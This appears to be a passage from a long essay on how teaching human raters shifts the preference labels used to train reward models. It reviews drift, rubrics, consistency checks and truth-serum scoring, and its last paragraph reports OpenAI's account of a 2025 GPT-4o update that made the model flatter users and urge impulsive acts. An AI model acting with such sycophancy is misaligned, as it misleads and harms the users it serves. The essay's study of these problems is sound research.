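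People can also become more accurate by working with an accurate model. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points after they worked with an accurate algorithm. They gave their estimates before seeing the algorithm's, so they weren't copying.

Teaching might even reduce the bias that training adds, by making the labels less noisy. Glickman and Sharot found that their network amplified a small lean mainly when its training labels were noisy. When they introduced a 3-point lean into otherwise accurate labels, the network's lean was also 3 points. With the same lean in people's labels, which were 63 per cent accurate, the network's lean grew to 15 points, and with random labels it grew to 50. In the toy model, if cleaner labels cut b from 0.1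 to 0.02, a loop with k at 0.8 would settle at an error of 0.1, no worse than without teaching. Whether cleaner labels would make up for the stronger pull has to be tested, and the answer could differ between projects.

A reward model may be unable to distinguish a slip from a sincere minority view. If 100 labels on pairs that differ in tone include five slips and 20 honest choices that most raters wouldn't make, a model that predicts the majority's choice would flag all 25. If raters defer to the flags equally often in both cases, they will change four honest labels for each slip they correct.

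Designers could improve those odds by showing the rater the pair again with the answers in the opposite order, without telling her which one the model favoured or why the pair had come back. She will probably change her choice if she misread the pair the first time, and repeat it if she meant it. This uses the model to find questionable labels but leaves the decision to her. Every flagged pair requires an extra judgment, though. She may also guess that a repeated pair means she got something "wrong", so designers should repeat some pairs that weren't flagged.

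### Which safeguards would reveal the drift

The toy model also shows what different checks would detect. The table gives the differences in score gap once the loop has settled, with b = 0.1.

| Check | Untaught raters (k = 0) | Taught raters (k = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model against the labels it learned from | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second reward model with the same labels and bias | 0 | 0 |
| Reward model against labels from before the teaching | 0.1 | 0.5 |
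| Taught raters against untaught raters | 0 | 0.4 |

Designers could have raters commit to an answer before seeing the model's. This protects the label on that pair from the model's influence, and recording both the first answer and any revision shows how often raters defer to the model. But Glickman and Sharot's participants answered first every time, and their first answers still drifted. The safeguard therefore works fully only for raters who haven't already learned from the model on other pairs.

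A second reward model adds little if it learns from the same taught labels, because the teaching has already shifted them. Models can also share tendencies without sharing labels. Schroeder and colleagues found an F1 score of 0.62 between GPT-4's tags and Llama's, although each model scored below 0.5 against unaided people. Two models may therefore agree on something that most people wouldn't choose. The Skywork project used a second reward model trained only on human-verified data. This is better because the data come from a different source, but how much better depends on how independent those human labels were.

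A fixed validation set labelled before the teaching can reveal the full error of 0.5, as long as nobody uses it to choose teaching examples or training settings. Someone also has to act on the results. The Skywork researchers checked each round against a human-labelled set, but only for reference, and would have continued the process whatever the scores were. Such a set also goes out of date. Llama 2's developers needed new comparisons because new chatbots write different answers, and old labels can't show how people would judge those.

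Designers can avoid the problem of age by having new people judge current pairs without a lesson. Schroeder and colleagues could tell that the score of 0.79 was inflated only because they had a group that saw no suggestions. The comparison doesn't need many labels if the drift runs in the same direction across many pairs. With one label on each of 400 pairs like the tone example, designers could estimate a 60 per cent share to within about five points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from the model's prediction of 71 per cent. They would need new people each time, since anyone who has been through the lessons no longer counts as untaught.

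Untaught raters can also limit the drift if designers train on their labels. When a share u of the training labels comes from them, the effective pull falls from k to (1 − u)k. With k at 0.8, the final error falls from 0.5 to 0.28 if a fifth of the labels are untaught, and to 0.17 if half are. The untaught labels will contain more slips, so designers would accept some noise to keep the model tied to what people prefer without its help.

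Changing what raters see could lower k itself. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people a model's two leading candidate answers on 122 questions where its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and did not change significantly when it was wrong. For preference pairs, the equivalent might be to show raters the best case for each answer without a verdict. Designers could also measure k by occasionally giving raters deliberately bad advice. In the 2021 study of medical notes, the researchers removed the correct label from a quarter of the harder suggestion lists to see whether people would look further. With the rent pair, designers could recommend the answer with the wrong figure and count how many raters accept it, but they would have to keep those labels out of the training data and tell the raters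 afterwards.

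## Checkable criteria and matters of taste

Designers can test raters by recommending the answer with the wrong rent, because anyone can look up a rent, but they can't test judgments of tone this way because there is no correct amount of warmth to look up. Designers who follow Coyne's advice to collect a separate label for each quality have to work out which qualities they can test this way.

### What a lesson does to each part

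In the original rent pair, the short, blunt answer A gives the correct rent of 1,400, and the long, warm answer B gives 1,300. Whether the rent is correct is a checkable criterion, meaning a part of the judgment that can be tested without relying on anyone's preference. A rater who thinks 1,300 is right is wrong even if the designers agree with her. The designers can teach her the skill of looking up rents and measure it with rents they haven't shown her.

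Once the designers supply a written policy, raters can check whether an answer complies with it. Suppose the policy requires figures to be within 10 per cent of the true value and forbids the chatbot to tell users what to do about major life decisions. B's figure is about 7 per cent too low, so it passes the first rule. A breaks the second, because it tells the user when to move and when to stay put. A rater can get both points right while thinking the policy is foolish. The lesson has taught her a rule, but the fact that she can apply it is no evidence that the rule makes answers better.

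Tone and length are mostly matters of taste, and informed, careful people may disagree about them without anyone being wrong. But some aspects of both can be measured. Anyone can count words, and raters can learn to score how warm an answer is if the designers show them example answers that score a 2 and a 5. Whether a rater likes that much warmth is a separate question. Training that changes her answer to that question replaces her preference, or at least the preference she reports.

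| Part of the judgment | What settles it | What a lesson can do |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rent right? | Local listings | Build a skill |
| Does the answer follow the policy? | The policy, where its wording is clear | Convey a rule |
| How warm or long is the answer? | Reference examples or a word count | Teach a shared scale |
| Is that much warmth or length welcome? | Only people's preferences | Replace a preference |

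### Describing a soup and liking it

According to Ares and Varela's *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*, food companies traditionally use different people to describe a product and to say whether they like it. For descriptions, companies choose people with a good sense of taste and smell, then train them to rate qualities such as texture consistently. For liking, they ask ordinary consumers of the product, who judge it as a whole. *Sensory Data Publications*, publication guidance from the Society of Sensory Professionals, says that "trained descriptive panelists should never be used" to measure liking.

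Ares and Varela give two reasons. Training teaches people to leave out their personal preferences and judge by specific criteria, and a trained panel is usually too small to represent a market. A company could enlarge the panel by training more people, but they too would learn to leave out their preferences.

The evidence is weaker than the confident advice suggests. In *The Relationship Between Consumer Preferences and Trained Panel Responses*, Shepherd, Griffiths and Smith (1988) had a trained panel describe eight dried tomato soups and rate their liking for each. Consumers tried four of the soups at home. The two groups had different patterns of overall preference, and the researchers concluded that trained panels are unsuitable for measuring liking. But the groups may have had different tastes before anyone was trained. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to train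 a random half of the consumers and compare the two halves.

The researchers also tried to explain each trained panellist's own liking by the soups' measured characteristics, using a simple model in which liking rises steadily in one direction. The model fitted only six of the 15 panellists well. Eight soups are too few for a proper test, as the researchers acknowledge, but the panellists evidently didn't have a simple shared standard for enjoying soup, even though they described it in a shared way.

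Ares and Varela dispute the tradition's other claim, that untrained people can't describe products reliably. Individual consumers' ratings vary a lot, especially on complex qualities such as creaminess, but in several studies their averages showed the same differences between products as a trained panel's. The first few training sessions bring the largest gains. Trained assessors do better mainly on the kinds of product they trained on.

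For preference labels, this suggests giving one group a short course in scoring warmth and accuracy, and asking an untrained group which answer it prefers. People who learned to score warmth in housing advice may not score it equally well in medical advice. Someone eating soup experiences most of what she is judging, but a chatbot user can enjoy answer B without noticing that the rent is wrong. The user's enjoyment is therefore good evidence about the tone but poor evidence about the answer as a whole.

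### Same scores, different winner

Separate scores don't get rid of taste, because someone still has to combine them. Suppose every rater gives A a 5 for accuracy and a 2 for warmth, and gives B a 4 and a 5. A rater who puts a weight of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on warmth will choose A:

A = 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4

B = 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2

A rater with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 will choose B:

A = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8

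B = 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4

The raters give each answer the same scores for accuracy and warmth, but they disagree about which answer is better because they weight the two qualities differently. The answers tie when the weight on accuracy is 0.75, so if 60 of 100 raters give it less weight than that, the raters split 60/40. Two raters picked at random then agree on the scores 100 per cent of the time and on the better answer 52 per cent of the time. Further training in how to score accuracy and warmth can't close that gap.

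The scoring scale can also contain a hidden weight. All the raters know that B's rent figure is 100 too low, but one of them might give it a 3 for accuracy instead of a 4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, B's total would fall to 3.8, level with A. Raters can check the rent, but they have to use their own judgment about how many points to deduct for the error unless the designers have written a rule.

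Designers can narrow down a rater's weights from her choices. If she prefers B to A, her weight on accuracy is below 0.75. If she also prefers A to a third answer that scores 3 for accuracy and 5 for warmth, her weight is above 0.6, where A and the third answer tie. This assumes that she adds up points the same way each time. In practice, she may care much more about accuracy when the user is short of money, or refuse to let any amount of warmth make up for a dangerous error.

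### When written principles conflict

Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that writing the weights into the policy can't remove the need for judgment. He draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, which has long studied how a general rule applies to a particular case. A clear rule can still leave open which features of a case matter or how the rule ranks against another. For example, the ban on telling users what to do seems clear, but it doesn't settle whether B breaks it by suggesting a visit before she decides.

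Buyl and colleagues measured how raters use their freedom when a set of principles doesn't settle which answer is better. When principles favour different answers, the rater has to decide which principle takes priority. When no principle favours either answer, she can choose freely, and the principles won't explain her choice.

For each pair of conflicting principles, the researchers counted how often the rater sided with each one. They converted these counts into priority scores using the formula that links preference labels to reward scores. If accuracy and kindness were the only principles, and the rater sided with accuracy in 75 of 100 conflicts, the priority score of accuracy would exceed that of kindness by ln(75/25), or about 1.10.

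In Anthropic's harmlessness data, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked highest. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked low, as expected in data collected to reduce harm. No principle took priority every time. This ranking was part of what models learned from the labels, although nobody had written it down.

The ranking needs some caution because it depends on GPT-4o's reading of the principles and counts only the direction of a conflict, not its size. A rater who forgives a small error in a kind answer has favored kindness over accuracy, but she might not forgive an error ten times as large. If most errors in a dataset are small, accuracy will seem to matter less to raters than it does.

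Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles would leave fewer pairs uncovered but probably create more conflicts. Narrower principles could reduce conflicts but might leave more pairs uncovered.

The raters' priorities also didn't pass reliably into chatbots. The researchers compared rankings of principles by the share of pairs that appeared in opposite orders. On the harmlessness data, two reward models trained on the human labels differed from the raters on 14 and 21 per cent of pairs. Two chatbots trained with those reward models differed on 71 and 44 per cent, about the same as before training. However, the researchers had the chatbots choose between two existing answers, and Razeghi argues that such tests can miss how a model behaves when it writes its own. Given the rent question, a chatbot might ask what the new salary is, which neither A nor B does.

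He recommends that people record why one principle outweighed another, much as judges publish their reasoning. Raters would still have to use their judgment, but others could then challenge it.

### Hume's competent judges

In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, David Hume held that some people can be better judges than others of something that has no correct answer. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather strap at the bottom.

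The key shows that the two men noticed something the others had missed. Hume thought that judges of art could differ in the same way. He describes a good critic as someone who has sound sense and fine perception, has improved them by practice and by comparing many works, and is free of prejudice. He takes the joint verdict of such critics as the standard of taste.

Hume thought that even good critics could disagree because of differences in temperament or in the customs of their age or country. A young man may prefer the love poet Ovid, and an older one the historian Tacitus. Hume called such preferences "innocent and unavoidable" and thought it pointless to argue about them, because no standard could settle the argument.

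On this view, designers can improve a rater's taste by having her read many answers, compare good ones with mediocre ones and look for details she missed. She may come to see that B's sympathetic opening could fit any question about moving. If she then likes B less, she has learned something, as the drinkers did when they saw the key. If she has noticed everything the designers have noticed and still prefers B, the difference is one of temperament, and they should stop correcting her.

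Competent judges are hard to identify. Choosing people because they like the right answers is circular, and it has the same fault as grading raters against the designers' own gold labels. Hume replied that whether someone has the qualities of a good critic is a question of fact. Designers can at least test perception without assuming which answer is better, for example by planting a contradiction in the third paragraph of an answer and seeing who finds it. That test doesn't show how much a contradiction should count against a kind answer, and a prejudiced person could still pass it.

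### Disagreement without a mistake

Max Kölbel's article *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) concerns disagreements in which one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. Many people would describe an argument about whether B's tone is better than A's as faultless.

According to one short argument, two raters can't disagree about whether B's tone is better without one of them being at fault. Either B's tone is better or it isn't, so one rater believes something untrue, which is a mistake.

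Kölbel argues that the truth of some claims depends on a person's perspective. "Response B's tone is better" can be true in one rater's perspective and untrue in another's, and a rater is mistaken only if she believes something that is untrue in her own perspective.

The main objection to relativism is that it can treat both raters as faultless only by denying that they disagree. Someone in London who says it is afternoon doesn't disagree with someone in New York who says it is morning. If each rater is right from her own perspective, the raters don't seem to disagree either. A relativist can reply that the two raters are considering the same claim, and that nobody could accept both verdicts from a single perspective. Philosophers still dispute whether this is enough for a real disagreement.

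If Kölbel is right, a rater can still be wrong about a matter of taste. For instance, she might choose response B in a hurry when rereading it would irritate her. Designers can help by giving her time and letting her compare the two responses. But they can't correct her by saying they prefer A, because their perspective doesn't make her belief false.

His critics' views give designers little more justification for correcting raters according to their own preference. If one rater is mistaken, the designers need evidence about which one, and their own preference isn't evidence. If the raters are only reporting what they like, there is nothing to correct. The exception is the extension role, where the designers' perspective is the standard.

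### Scoring qualities separately

The raters for Nvidia's HelpSteer2 scored each answer separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, using five-point scales. They then said which answer they preferred overall and how strongly, and wrote down why (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer2-Preference*).

Overall preferences closely followed the difference in helpfulness scores, with a correlation of 0.90. But when two answers had the same helpfulness score, the combined label still favoured one of them 45.5 per cent of the time, so the scores didn't capture everything behind a choice. Helpfulness is also close to an overall judgment, so raters may have weighed correctness against length when scoring it.

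The researchers tested whether reward models benefit from the extra detail, using RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons in which one answer counts as correct. A model trained on all five scores got 92.4 out of 100, while one trained on helpfulness alone got 93.0. The researchers note that a single score also avoids conflicts between the five qualities and the need to choose weights. But raters must then weigh the qualities themselves.

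Written reasons didn't help either. A model trained to write a justification before choosing scored 88.1, while the same kind of model trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0. These results date from late 2024 and may not hold for newer models. RewardBench also fixes the winner of each pair in advance, so it can't test whether separate scores help a model serve users with different tastes. Separate scores and reasons might still be worth collecting so that people can inspect the labels, even if they don't make a reward model more accurate.

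The project also shows how processing can hide disagreement about which answer is better overall. For each pair, the researchers kept the three most similar preferences. They then dropped the 10 per cent of pairs where even these were far apart, and the 22 per cent where the average rounded to zero. Kappa, weighted to penalise large disagreements more heavily, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Wang and colleagues take the final figure as a sign of good reliability, but keeping the closest three of four or five numbers would raise agreement even if the numbers were random. If four raters gave −2, 1, 2 and 2, where a negative number favours the first answer, the −2 would be removed, whether that rater was careless or weighed the answers' qualities differently.

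### Rubrics as rewards

Another approach replaces the overall preference with a checklist. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate list of criteria, or rubric, for each question. A second model checked an answer against each criterion. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

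The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding common pitfalls.

A rubric for the rent question might have four criteria:

- The rent is within 5 per cent of the true figure (essential, 1.0).
- The answer suggests a way to try out the city before deciding (important, 0.7).
- It acknowledges that leaving friends is hard (optional, 0.3).
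- It is under 100 words long (optional, 0.3).

A meets the criteria for rent and length, so its reward is 1.3 / 2.3, or 0.57. B meets the other two and gets 1.0 / 2.3, or 0.43. If the designers decide that acknowledging friends is "important", B wins by 0.52 to 0.48. If they keep the original weights but accept rents within 10 per cent, B wins by 0.87 to 0.57. Every criterion is fairly easy to check, but the winner still depends on which criteria the designers choose and how much each one counts.

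Gunjal and colleagues used rubric-based rewards to train a small model on medical and science questions. Compared with training on a model's direct score out of ten, their best method gave relative improvements of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a medical test graded with physicians' rubrics, and 7 per cent on a multiple-choice science test. The science result is useful because that test isn't graded with rubrics. Generic criteria such as "the response is concise" worked less well than criteria written for each question.

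The best method showed the judging model the whole rubric and let it weigh the criteria itself and give a single score, instead of using the fixed weights. The researchers found that fixed weights gave more control but could be brittle. In another test, removing the importance labels changed the HealthBench score only from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent, possibly because good medical answers tend to meet most criteria at once, so the weights rarely decide the winner. Weights matter much more when answers trade one quality for another, as in the rent pair.

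The rubrics also depended on someone's idea of a good answer. The trained model scored 35.9 per cent on HealthBench when the rubric-writing model could see a reference answer, and 32.0 per cent when it could not. The higher score was close to the 34.8 per cent achieved with human-written rubrics. A reference answer can give the rubric-writing model facts, such as the correct dose of a drug, but it could also pass on the designers' taste. For the rent question, a warm reference answer would probably lead to a criterion about friends.

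Rubrics can also work alongside rewards for checkable answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a project that rewarded correct answers on questions that had them and used rubrics to score open-ended ones. The combination did better than either method alone. The survey also mentions rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss.

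### Harm and helpfulness

Some parts of a judgment are hard to check even though they aren't matters of taste. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which discusses AI systems that do safety research, makes a related distinction between crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks, which don't. Reasonable experts may disagree about fuzzy tasks, and on some of them human judgment is also systematically wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely and wrongly believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, though whether it existed was a question of fact.

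Helpfulness depends partly on facts that raters can't check. When a user asks whether to take a job, for example, nobody labelling the responses can know whether she will be glad in a year that she took it. Designers who treat everything they can't check as taste will stop teaching raters in areas where better information could improve their labels. But some disagreements really are about taste, and if designers treat every one as a question of fact, they will "correct" people who simply like a warmer tone.

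Harm raises the same problem with higher stakes. Suppose a user is locked out of her new flat and asks how to open the lock. One answer explains how, and the other tells her to call a locksmith. Raters may disagree about whether the method works, how many people who ask this are burglars, and whether a burglar could easily find the instructions elsewhere. These are factual questions, though some would be hard to answer. Whether the instructions break the company's policy on crime depends on what the policy says.

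Suppose the raters agree that the instructions would let 1,000 people back into their homes and help one burglar. They could still disagree about which answer is better. Calling this a matter of taste seems wrong, because many of them would think the others were making a moral mistake, and philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. Whether or not they do, teaching the raters about locks or crime statistics wouldn't end the disagreement. Designers might end it with a worked example in which the answer recommending a locksmith always wins, but only by telling raters how to weigh a burglary against a thousand lockouts.

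Collecting separate labels makes this weighing easier to see. PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the datasets that Buyl and colleagues studied, records which answer is more helpful, which is safer, and which is preferred overall. The priorities behind the overall labels differed from those behind the helpfulness labels on 26 per cent of principle pairs, and from those behind the safety labels on 32 per cent. Raters may have given helpfulness slightly more weight, but each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the difference could be due to chance.

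Designers can often let the user choose the tone, since she has to read the answer, but they can't leave the question about the lock to her, because a burglary would harm someone who isn't part of the conversation.

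## Testing taught labels without the designers' answers

Nobody can look up whether a stranger locked out of her flat should get instructions for getting in or a locksmith's number. If designers teach raters to prefer the locksmith and then grade them on that preference, they only find out whether the raters learned it. Some tests don't use the designers' answers, but a badly taught rater can pass any one of them.

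### Giving the same label twice

The simplest test is to show raters the same pair again some time later, with the order of the answers swapped. Besides catching slips, this can show whether a 60/40 split comes from disagreement between raters or from indecision within each one. If 60 raters always prefer the warm answer and 40 never do, everyone will repeat their choice. If all 100 pick the warm answer six times in ten, each will repeat their choice only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

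*How Humans Help LLMs* turns the idea into a way of monitoring raters. The company slips duplicated pairs into a rater's work and counts how often her two labels match. As in the model of golden questions, she pays attention to a share of the pairs, here called η, and guesses on the rest, where her labels match half the time. Even with full attention, her labels differ on a share δ/2 of the pairs. The chance of a match is therefore

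1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

When δ is 0.1, a fully attentive rater agrees with herself 95 per cent of the time, and one who pays attention to four pairs in five does so 86 per cent of the time.

Comparing her with an expert works much less well on debatable pairs. Let p be the chance that an attentive rater prefers the warm answer and q the chance that the expert does. The rater and the expert then agree with probability

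(1 + cη)/2, where c = 4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

If p is 0.6 and q is 0.9, c is only 0.16. A fully attentive rater agrees with the expert 58 per cent of the time and the less attentive one 56.4 per cent, so telling them apart would take thousands of such pairs. The paper calculates that, even on optimistic assumptions, an expert would have to inspect between 100 and 500 labels per rater on three of the four preference datasets it examined. The fourth contained mostly clear-cut pairs and required far fewer.

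The advantage depends on δ being small, meaning that attentive people nearly always have a settled preference. If many are torn, an honest but undecided rater looks just like a lazy one. She may also remember her first choice, so the repeat shouldn't come too soon.

A badly taught rater can pass this test easily. If she has learned to always choose the shorter answer, whatever it contains, she will give the same label every time she sees the same pair. A simple rule is easier to repeat than a judgment that weighs several things, so a lesson could make a rater more consistent while making her labels worse.

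### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues use consistency to check whether the rater had a preference to begin with. They sort labels into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from a rater who has no opinion but has to choose something. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing page. Only the fourth kind, a genuine preference, gives designers all the information they expect from a label.

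To tell these apart, the researchers propose checking whether a rater judges the same item similarly at different times, when it is reworded and when its position changes. They also propose checking whether her judgments on separate items involving the same value are consistent with each other. They tried the first two checks on the PRISM chatbot ratings and on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

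The researchers looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. By that measure, 20 per cent of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

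In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt, answer and model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference that hadn't settled. The 57 per cent classed as non-attitudes can't be generalised to all labels, because the researchers chose these 44 cases for being inconsistent. They also based the classes largely on content. For example, they counted a changed score for a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a view about. But PRISM participants scored answers alongside others, so the same greeting may have looked better next to worse answers.

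PluriHarms compared ratings of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent despite different wording. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of 281 comparisons. One person gave a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls a 100, and a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels a 0. That gap is hard to defend, because both prompts involved defeating safety mechanisms. However, there were only three pairs of prompts, so one badly matched pair could account for many of the large differences.

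The most important result for training is that leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of the PluriHarms prompts. The less consistent half of the raters also rated harm about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency didn't simply cancel out.

The filtered verdicts may not be the right ones. A strict rater who scores nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 can't show a 15-point gap, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can. Some of the link between consistency and strictness could therefore come from the scale, and the filter might be removing permissive people along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

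They also point out that their method can't detect a rater who consistently misunderstands a word. She may always take "helpful" to mean "informative" when the designers meant something else, or her lesson may have taught her the wrong meaning. To find her, designers would have to ask her what she thinks the word means.

Rewording the question can catch a different fault, where raters apply a lesson only when the question echoes it. Designers could ask one group of raters which answer is better and another group which is worse. If 95 per cent of the first group call the warm answer better but 30 per cent of the second call it worse, many raters are responding to the question rather than the answers. This test would not catch a rater who consistently applies a bad rule.

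These findings suggest that an untaught label doesn't always express a view the rater already held. If she had no view about warmth before the lesson, the lesson didn't overwrite one, and her first label may have depended on the page layout or the pair she saw just before. But this doesn't make her taught label any more authentic. Untaught raters are a useful comparison because they show what the lesson changed, even if they had no firm views to begin with.

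### Standing by the judgment

A rater might follow a lesson all week even though she thinks it is foolish. Designers can test whether she endorses it by having someone explain what it was meant to teach, give her the best case for each answer, including the case against the rule, and ask her to choose again. The delivery-van researchers ran a simple version of this test when they asked participants how much they agreed with the rule they had learned.

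If a labeler who was taught to prefer blunt answers still chooses one after hearing why others want warmth, her label is at least more than obedience. But people like to defend choices they have already made, and she learned arguments for the blunt answer in the lesson. She may also worry about her job. It would help if someone other than the designers ran the test, after she had been paid and with a promise that her answers wouldn't reach her supervisor. If she changes her mind, the argument for warmth may just have been better written.

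Asking people again weeks later avoids some of this, because the examples are no longer fresh. The test also needs an untaught group, because opinions can shift without any lesson. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse in which many people answered the same political questions almost at random when asked again months later.

Suppose a lesson raises the share of raters who choose the warm answer from 60 to 95 per cent, but six weeks later the share has fallen to 70 per cent. In an untaught group, the share was 60 per cent both times, so the lesson's effect has shrunk from 35 points to 10. Most raters may never have accepted the rule they were taught, or they may have forgotten it. Designers can test this by reminding half the raters of the rule. If those raters return to 95 per cent, forgetting was probably the cause, although the reminder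 also tells them which answer the designers want.

A lesson in facts shouldn't fail this test merely because people later forget the facts. For example, forgetting what flats cost is not the same as changing your mind about rents.

A false belief can also last for months. If the lesson convinced her that users hate long answers, and she never meets a user who likes them, she may defend the belief sincerely. The test shows whether she holds a view or only pretends to at work, but not whether she would still hold it if she knew more.

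### Rewarding honest answers

Designers could also pay raters in a way that encourages honesty even when nobody can check the answer. The economist Drazen Prelec proposed one such method in 2004, called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an opinion and predicts how many others will give each opinion. The method rewards opinions that are more common than people predicted. MIT lists artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and forecasting among the method's applications.

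The score for an opinion is

ln(share who gave it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. If 40 per cent of raters prefer the blunt answer but the average prediction was 25 per cent, everyone who chose it scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. Those who chose the warm answer score ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, if the average prediction for it was 75 per cent. A separate score rewards accurate predictions, so that people have no reason to distort those.

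This should encourage honesty rather than guessing at surprises because a person's own opinion tells her something about other people's. If she likes blunt answers, she is herself one example of a person who does, so she should expect such people to be a bit more common than others think.

Suppose that either 50 or 30 per cent of a population prefers the blunt answer, and that the two cases are equally likely. A rater who prefers the blunt answer herself should put the chance of the 50 per cent case at 0.625, so she should expect 42.5 per cent of people to share her preference. A rater who prefers the warm answer should expect 38.3 per cent of people to prefer the blunt one. If everyone else answers honestly, the first rater can expect an average score of 0.03 for answering honestly and −0.05 for claiming to prefer warmth. The second can expect 0.01 for honesty and −0.07 for lying. Both raters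 can therefore expect a higher score for honesty, though the differences are small.

The argument assumes that there are many respondents, that they start from the same beliefs about the population, and that the others are honest. Teaching can make these assumptions false. If a lesson leads every rater to choose the warm answer, and they all expect everyone to choose it, the score is ln(1/1) = 0, whether the lesson is good or bad.

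The result can be worse when a lesson works better than raters expect. Suppose 95 per cent choose warmth after the lesson, but everyone predicted 80 per cent. The majority scores ln(0.95/0.80), or 0.17, while the few who still honestly prefer bluntness score ln(0.05/0.20), or −1.39, because their opinion was rarer than people thought. In theory, they should have treated their own preference as evidence that it was more common, but the lesson has made that evidence unreliable.

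Even when the method works as intended, it rewards people for reporting what they believe, so a rater who sincerely believes what she learned from a bad lesson should still pass.

Designers might learn more from the prediction question alone. They could ask taught raters what share of ordinary users would choose the warm answer, then ask the users. Suppose 60% of users choose it. If the raters predict 60%, they know that many users don't share the policy they are applying. If they predict 95% and an untaught group predicts more accurately, the lesson may have distorted the raters' idea of what users want.

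### When both answers will do

A rater who finds both answers acceptable still has to pick one, and a lesson may change only how she breaks the tie. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how much information forced choices like this lose. The paper is mainly about testing AI judges, but its analysis also applies to taught raters.

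They compare forced choices with response sets, in which raters mark every reasonable option, much as the Malaysian participants did. They describe an ordinary label as the product of three things: what a rater would consistently accept if she were careful, the mistakes she makes, and how she chooses when she accepts more than one option. The researchers prove that even if nobody makes mistakes, forced choices can't reveal what people accept unless the options include a way to say "both".

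Suppose 100 people judge whether a comment is toxic. Thirty accept only "yes", 30 accept only "no", and 40 think either is reasonable. If everyone must pick one answer and those 40 pick "no" four times in five, 38 per cent of the answers will be "yes". An AI judge with the same spread of views that picked "yes" four times in five when either was reasonable would say "yes" 62 per cent of the time. The two would appear to disagree about toxicity, but they differ only in which answer they pick when they find both reasonable. The forced choices would also mislead a site that wanted to block anything most people could reasonably call toxic. It would leave the comment up, although 70 per cent of the people think "yes" is a reasonable answer.

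The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports tests on 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges picked with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31 per cent worse than judges picked with response sets. That is the largest difference, so it doesn't show how much designers would usually lose. In simulations for the first version, one rating per item when raters could express every combination was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item when they couldn't. Adding a "both are fine" button may therefore be cheaper than hiring more raters.

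For a teaching set, designers should collect response sets before and after the lesson. Imagine again that the share choosing warmth rises from 60 to 95 per cent. If nearly all raters accepted both answers before the lesson and still do, it has taught them which to choose when both are acceptable, and probably did little harm to their other judgments. If 40 per cent rejected the warm answer before and only 5 per cent do afterwards, the lesson has changed what raters report as acceptable. Designers would then want to know why, and they couldn't learn that from the rise to 95 per cent.

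A lesson can also make raters seem more open-minded than they are. Raters who have learned that the designers dislike complaints may accept every answer, and their response sets would then contain almost no information. Designers can check for this by including a few plainly unacceptable answers, such as gibberish, and seeing whether raters reject them.

### Asking the people who use the system

Because labels exist to train a system, designers could judge them by the resulting system instead of by the raters' opinions. They would train two chatbots, identical except that one uses labels from taught raters and the other uses labels from untaught raters, then let people outside the project use both without knowing which is which. Unlike the delivery van, a chatbot has no known reward to measure it against, so the obvious substitute is whether users like it.

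OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

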